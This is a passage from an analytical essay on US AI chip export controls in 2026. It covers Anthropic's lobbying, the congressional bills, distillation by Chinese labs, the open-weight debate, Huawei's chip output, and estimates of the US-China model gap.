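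So far the decision has had little visible effect on the amount of compute in China. Commerce granted licences in May 2026, but Nvidia reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

Anthropic had more success on remote access. A new BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will use their chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. That is about 760 H100s, less than half the diffusion rule's exemption for small purchases. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The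 rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

Anthropic's lobbying was probably not decisive. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, had introduced a bill on remote access in 2025 (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The rule also came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his ties to a former executive of a company that the government suspects of diverting chips to China. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

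### The bills in Congress

The Huang affair also helped four bills on chip exports, which Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) summarises:

- The **AI OVERWATCH Act** would give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips.
- The **Chip Security Act** would require companies to track where advanced chips are, to prevent smuggling.
- The **MATCH Act** would press allies to stop selling and servicing advanced chipmaking equipment for China.
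- The **Remote Access Security Act** would let the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

Most of these depend on the annual defence authorisation act, to which lawmakers attach unrelated bills because Congress passes it every year. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Senator Jim Banks had got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version in July. Roll Call reported that Senate Republicans also agreed to add the chip-tracking and equipment bills through a large package of amendments. The House has passed the remote access bill separately. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in November that he favoured limits on chip exports to China, but the new controls were still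 not law at the start of December.

The MATCH Act comes closest to what Chhabra requested. It would apply U.S. controls to allied companies' equipment if their governments did not adopt equivalent ones. The Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML, which makes lithography machines.

The Senate's AI OVERWATCH Act would give Anthropic less than it wants. According to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), it would extend the ban on the most advanced chips for 18 months and write the administration's H200 rule into law. Less advanced chips could still go to China under individual licences, but Commerce would first have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply or help unauthorised users gain remote access. The bill would therefore make H200 sales harder but leave them legal, a year after Chhabra asked the government to refuse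 them altogether.

Industry groups that represent the major AI companies and their suppliers lobbied hard against the bills. Anthropic was the notable exception.

### Distillation and the size of the lead

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic gave two main reasons, besides the talent of Chinese researchers, why Chinese models were only months behind despite China's shortage of chips. Chinese labs were getting American chips through smuggling and overseas data centres, and they were distilling American models. Anthropic wrote that if the United States and its allies stopped both, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It did not show how it had calculated this range.

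The paper describes Chinese labs opening thousands of fraudulent accounts in an organised operation to collect an American model's answers. Anthropic wanted Congress to make clear that such "distillation attacks" are illegal, and wanted American labs to share information about them with each other and with the government. It saw chip controls as part of the solution, because a lab needs a lot of compute to distil a model effectively.

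It is hard to write a law that covers only the attacks. *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) notes that distillation is fairly common in the AI industry. A broad ban could also apply to American researchers who train small models on the answers of larger ones. Anthropic's description suggests a narrower offence, based on fake accounts and evasion of access controls. The paper proposes no legal wording, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would limit the offence this way.

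*US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports more figures that Chhabra gave at the Aspen Security Forum in July 2026. He put America's average lead at six to nine months, about half the year to 18 months he said it could have been without distillation. He also said Anthropic was closing accounts involved in distillation "on the order of millions of accounts per week". That figure indicates the scale of the attempts, but not how much the Chinese models gained from them.

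The size of the lead also matters for Amodei's proposals to slow AI development. He suggests waiting 60 to 90 days between models. If Chinese labs kept working at full speed, one such wait could use up between a fifth and a half of a six-to-nine-month lead. With a two-year lead, American developers could wait several times and still be ahead.

### The dispute over open-weight models

Later in July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered sanctions on Chinese labs that it accused of distillation. Dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, signed an open letter asking Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does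 not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports a related criticism from David Sacks and others, who warned that safety rules could lead to regulatory capture by making it harder for smaller competitors to release models, which would benefit companies that sell closed models.

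Amodei answered in a post on Anthropic's website that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but thought open-weight models could be riskier than closed ones, partly because developers can't easily monitor their use. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not help, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be criminals or terrorists. He proposed a crackdown on large-scale distillation, compulsory safety tests for both open and closed models, and an end to American chip sales to China.

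The denial is consistent with Anthropic's filings. In 2025 the company asked for export restrictions on "certain model weights", but it never asked for the restrictions to cover open-weight models, and the diffusion rule it supported exempted those models.

The critics still have a point about compulsory testing. In June 2026 Anthropic had asked Congress to let the government block dangerous models. If a closed model fails a test, its developer can add safeguards and try again. But users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so a sufficiently capable one might never pass. Amodei's proposals would not restrict most open-weight models, but they could in practice prevent American companies from publishing the weights of their most powerful ones.

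Chinese developers could ignore such a testing law, which is one reason Amodei emphasizes chip controls so heavily. He argued in the July post that China "cannot build more powerful models than the US without US chips". In March 2025 Anthropic asked for controls on the H20, and 16 months later Amodei wanted to stop chip sales to China altogether.

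## What do the critics say, and how well do the replies hold?

Critics say chip controls give markets to China, serve Anthropic's own business, rest on a deadline that keeps changing, and fail to hold Chinese labs back. Anthropic's best evidence is that Chinese chip production is still tiny compared with Nvidia's. Anthropic's weakest reply is on cooperation with China over AI safety.

### Lost markets

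Oracle, which runs cloud data centres around the world, attacked the diffusion rule three weeks after its publication. In *America Last?*, Oracle executive Glueck (2025) called it "incomprehensible and unworkable". He accepted tighter limits on China but objected to rationing chips for everyone else. He argued that countries such as India, Brazil and Mexico would turn to Chinese suppliers, and that their money would spare Beijing the cost of subsidising its own chipmakers. In his view, these countries would accept weaker chips because they could install more of them.

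Glueck's objection about security holds up better than his objection about the compute caps. Trusted cloud companies could keep at most 25 percent of their AI compute in all Tier 2 countries together, and at most 7 percent in any one. Glueck divided 25 by 7 and concluded that the rule shrank 143 countries to three and a half. But 7 percent was a ceiling, and a company could have put 1 percent in each of 25 countries. On security, he objected that the rule held trusted companies' data centres to a federal standard that, by his reading, requires them to be under US jurisdiction, so none abroad could comply.

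He also argued that chips in an American company's cloud are safe, because the company knows where they are and what they are used for. But the *Financial Times* reported that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on export-controlled American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This was legal at the time because the law covered chip sales, not remote access.

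Anthropic replied to the argument about lost markets in a May 2026 paper. In the paper's pessimistic scenario, Huawei and Alibaba fill data centres in poorer countries with Chinese chips, which they can spare only because American chips meet demand inside China. On this view, keeping Nvidia's chips out of China protects its other foreign markets. This is plausible for now, because Huawei makes too few chips to sell many abroad.

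The Trump administration still sided with Oracle on the rule itself. The Commerce Department later called it "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", according to Tom's Hardware. The National's *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip export debate* (2025) describes Anthropic's support for the rule as unusual in the industry, and notes that the company wanted more chips for countries with "robust" data-centre security but did not define the word.

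### The smuggling stories

Nvidia argues that export controls cede foreign markets to competitors. It usually left policy fights to trade associations, according to Fortune (2025), but it publicly attacked the diffusion rule and criticized Anthropic that spring. Anthropic had written in the summary of its April comment that smugglers were evading export controls by hiding processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packing graphics chips "alongside live lobsters". An Nvidia spokesperson replied that American companies should focus on innovation and stop telling "tall tales" about people smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in such ways, Fortune reported.

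Both seizures were real, but they are poor evidence of AI chip smuggling. In the first, Chinese customs officers stopped a woman arriving from Macau with 202 Intel processors and nine iPhones under a fake belly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Smuggler Hid Over 200 Alder Lake CPUs in Fake Silicone Belly*. The processors were ordinary desktop models, which the AI chip controls do not cover. In the second, Hong Kong customs found 70 graphics cards in a cargo with 280 kilograms of lobster (3DTested's *Smugglers Hid 70 Graphics Cards Among 617 Pounds of Live Lobster*). Smugglers of such goods may simply want to avoid tax. Tyson notes in *Smuggler Nabbed with 306 CPUs Stuffed in Girdle* that mainland China charges 13 percent VAT on consumer goods, while Hong Kong and Macau charge none.

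The full comment also uses a poor example, a case of 53,000 smuggled chips worth $12 million, or about $226 each. By Anthropic's own figures, an H100 cost some $23,500, so these can't have been top AI chips either. Nvidia was right to object to the examples.

The suggestion that heavy AI hardware does not get smuggled was wrong. Federal prosecutors have since charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced American chips to China. Even at a server price of $50,000 per chip, that would be 50,000 chips, about as many H100s as the diffusion rule would have let a Tier 2 country buy through 2027. The charges have not been proven in court, but they involve heavy AI hardware in quantities large enough to matter.

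### Self-interest

David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025 and repeated the charge about Amodei's November 2026 proposals. He was objecting to safety regulation more than to chip controls. Amodei replied in 2025 that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no reason to hurt them, and that the California safety law it supported exempted smaller developers.

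Some Chinese commentators say Anthropic's position on China serves its commercial interests. In September 2026 Amodei called for measures to widen America's lead, including limits on chips and on access to American models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei wanted to protect his company from Chinese open models, which compete on cost and performance. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said an AI company becomes more valuable once people see it as "strategic infrastructure". Both spoke to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, for its article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). The article also quotes the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic.

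Anthropic can point to revenue it gave up. In September 2025 it stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operate, and Amodei later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. A company that cared only about short-term sales would not have done this. But the ban does not refute Xiao's argument about competitive advantage, because cutting off Chinese customers also makes it harder for Chinese labs to learn from Claude.

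Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, made a different complaint in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* in May 2026. He had expected Anthropic's paper to start a livelier debate. He wrote that many of the people best able to criticise it now work for Anthropic or hope to, including several former Biden officials who shaped AI policy. Chhabra fits that description. If Ding is right, Washington has fewer independent experts to check what the company tells it, though his remark does not show that those who work for Anthropic or hope to are insincere.

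A motive is a good reason to check an argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Nvidia and Oracle have motives too, since both would sell more under looser rules. It makes sense to put little weight on numbers that only Anthropic can vouch for, such as its possible lead of 12 to 24 months, and more on numbers that outsiders have worked out independently.

### The moving deadline

Ding's main criticism is of Anthropic's timelines. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and in May 2026 Anthropic set its scenarios in 2028. Ding has heard since 2017 that such AI is two years away, and he expects next year's paper to warn about 2030. He thinks the date matters a great deal for policy because, if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the controls bring less benefit and China has more time to build a chip industry that the controls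 cannot reach.

Ding is only partly right about the dates. Anthropic wrote that it expects transformative AI "to have arrived" by 2028, which is compatible with arrival in 2026 or 2027. But the period in which policy is supposed to matter most has moved. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI would be most important geopolitically over the next three to five years, a period ending between 2029 and 2031.

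The forecast of powerful AI has been fairly accurate so far. By December 2026 models could use a computer much as a person does, and they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled worker a day or more. In tests that CAISI (2026) published in May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 96 to 100 percent of the problems in three sets of competition mathematics and 79 percent in a set of expert-level science problems. Models have made similar progress in hacking. In a joint assessment in July by the British and American testing institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), the best American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network. The full attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

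The evidence is thinner for the rest of Anthropic's definition, which includes doing Nobel-level work in most fields, working for weeks without help, and controlling laboratories and factories. So the forecast has not fully come true, but its deadline is the end of 2027. It already looks much more accurate than Ding's joke implied.

Ding's argument about how fast AI spreads is stronger than his argument about what it can do. The more than ten general-purpose technologies he has studied took decades to change economies. Electricity changed armies just as slowly, and mostly through communications, transport and logistics instead of new weapons. Anthropic claims that a government could field a new military capability in "weeks, not years". Ding traces this claim to a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where development cycles did shrink to weeks, but he thinks people have overhyped the role of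 AI in drones.

Even AI companies have to reorganise to use AI. Ding gives the example of three OpenAI engineers who built a product entirely from AI-written code and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the code. He also doubts that China would adopt AI quickly, because its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

The Chinese government seems to care more about adoption than about having the smartest model. Kyle Chan told the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout manufacturing, health care, research and government, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. In a contest over adoption, a lead of a few months in the best model is worth less than Anthropic suggests, though China would still need a lot of chips to run AI at that scale.

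How fast AI spreads depends on the use. Changing an economy or an army means changing how thousands of organisations work, and Ding's history is a good guide to how fast that happens. A cyberattack needs only a small team and a capable model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as their monthly average in 2025, and an attacker with the same model could have looked for those bugs first. Anthropic's case for urgency is therefore much stronger for hacking than for economic or military power in general.

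### China's own chips

Ding and others argue that controls push China to make its own advanced chips and to build supply chains that future controls can't affect. Anthropic answers that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls, and that Huawei's computing output is still falling relative to Nvidia's, from 4 percent in 2026 to 2 percent in 2027.

A detailed estimate from Epoch AI supports the first figure. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful, so its output would equal 23 million H100s and Huawei's 880,000, or just under 4 percent of Nvidia's.

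Huawei's biggest constraint is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. China makes little of it. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's chips for 2026 use a slower kind of memory, and another 430,000 use foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China makes for it in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

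This does not quite answer the critics, because controls could be speeding up China's chip industry even as its share shrinks. Huawei's production has nearly doubled since 2025, when it made 800,000 chips, but Nvidia is growing faster still. Nobody can observe how much China would have built without the controls. Epoch AI also expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to narrow from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, although it thinks Huawei's chips will remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

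Anthropic is probably right about this decade, but Ding is worried about the next one, so whether the controls do more good than harm depends largely on which of them is right about timing.

### Cooperation on safety

Ding also warns that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China on AI safety. The US and China might one day want to verify an agreement by monitoring chips, which would be harder if the US had spent years denying them to China. He accepts that the controls may be justified despite this harm but wants Anthropic to admit it. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei contradicts himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow it down.

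Anthropic replies that talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. It adds that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. The lack of published results is a reason to want talks, but it does not show that a larger American lead would make them succeed. A government that is far behind may be more willing to bargain, or it may suspect that any deal would keep it behind. Amodei's plan to slow AI development depends on which reaction is more likely, and Anthropic gives no evidence on this.

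### The gap between the models

The simplest objection to the controls is that Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding. American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI" (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*).

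Evaluators usually measure the gap by taking a model's score and finding when a leading model first reached it. CAISI did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro with a mix of public and private tests. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers hacking ability, while Epoch AI and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used general indexes.

| Measured by | Model | Gap |
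|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, on tests it chose | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, hacking only | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Kimi K3 | 95 days at release |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

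The choice of tests explains much of the spread. Developers tend to report the tests their models do well on, and public test questions may have been in a model's training data. The gap can also be wider in the areas that most worry security officials. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack. In another test, it took full control of the target program in none of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20.

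The gap also changes from month to month. On one widely used index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 at its launch in October, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of every other American model (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. A fair estimate of the gap in December 2026 is about three months on general tests, and probably more on hacking.

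A gap this small has two possible explanations. The controls may be failing because Chinese labs have found methods that need fewer advanced chips, which would be a reason to drop them. Or the labs may still need American chips and models and be getting them through smuggling, rented data centres and distillation, which would be a reason to tighten the controls. The size of the gap doesn't show which explanation is right.

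Choosing between them requires other evidence, and there is some for each. According to US government and media reports that Anthropic cites, DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips. Executives at leading Chinese labs also say that a shortage of compute holds them back, which would be odd if they had learned to do without it. On the other hand, in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese columnist She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026) points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on Kimi K3 even after American labs had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is a fair reply to the claim that Chinese labs only copy, but Moonshot could have used answers collected earlier, and those defences don't prevent labs from using smuggled or rented chips.

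The leak explanation seems more likely, but it is a little too convenient for Anthropic. If a large gap means controls work and a small one means they need tightening, no result could count against them. A better test is whether the gap grows when a leak closes. The new rule on remote access should provide that test, because data centres that rent large numbers of American chips to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. If Chinese labs lose those chips and their next models are still only three months behind, the critics will have a much stronger case.
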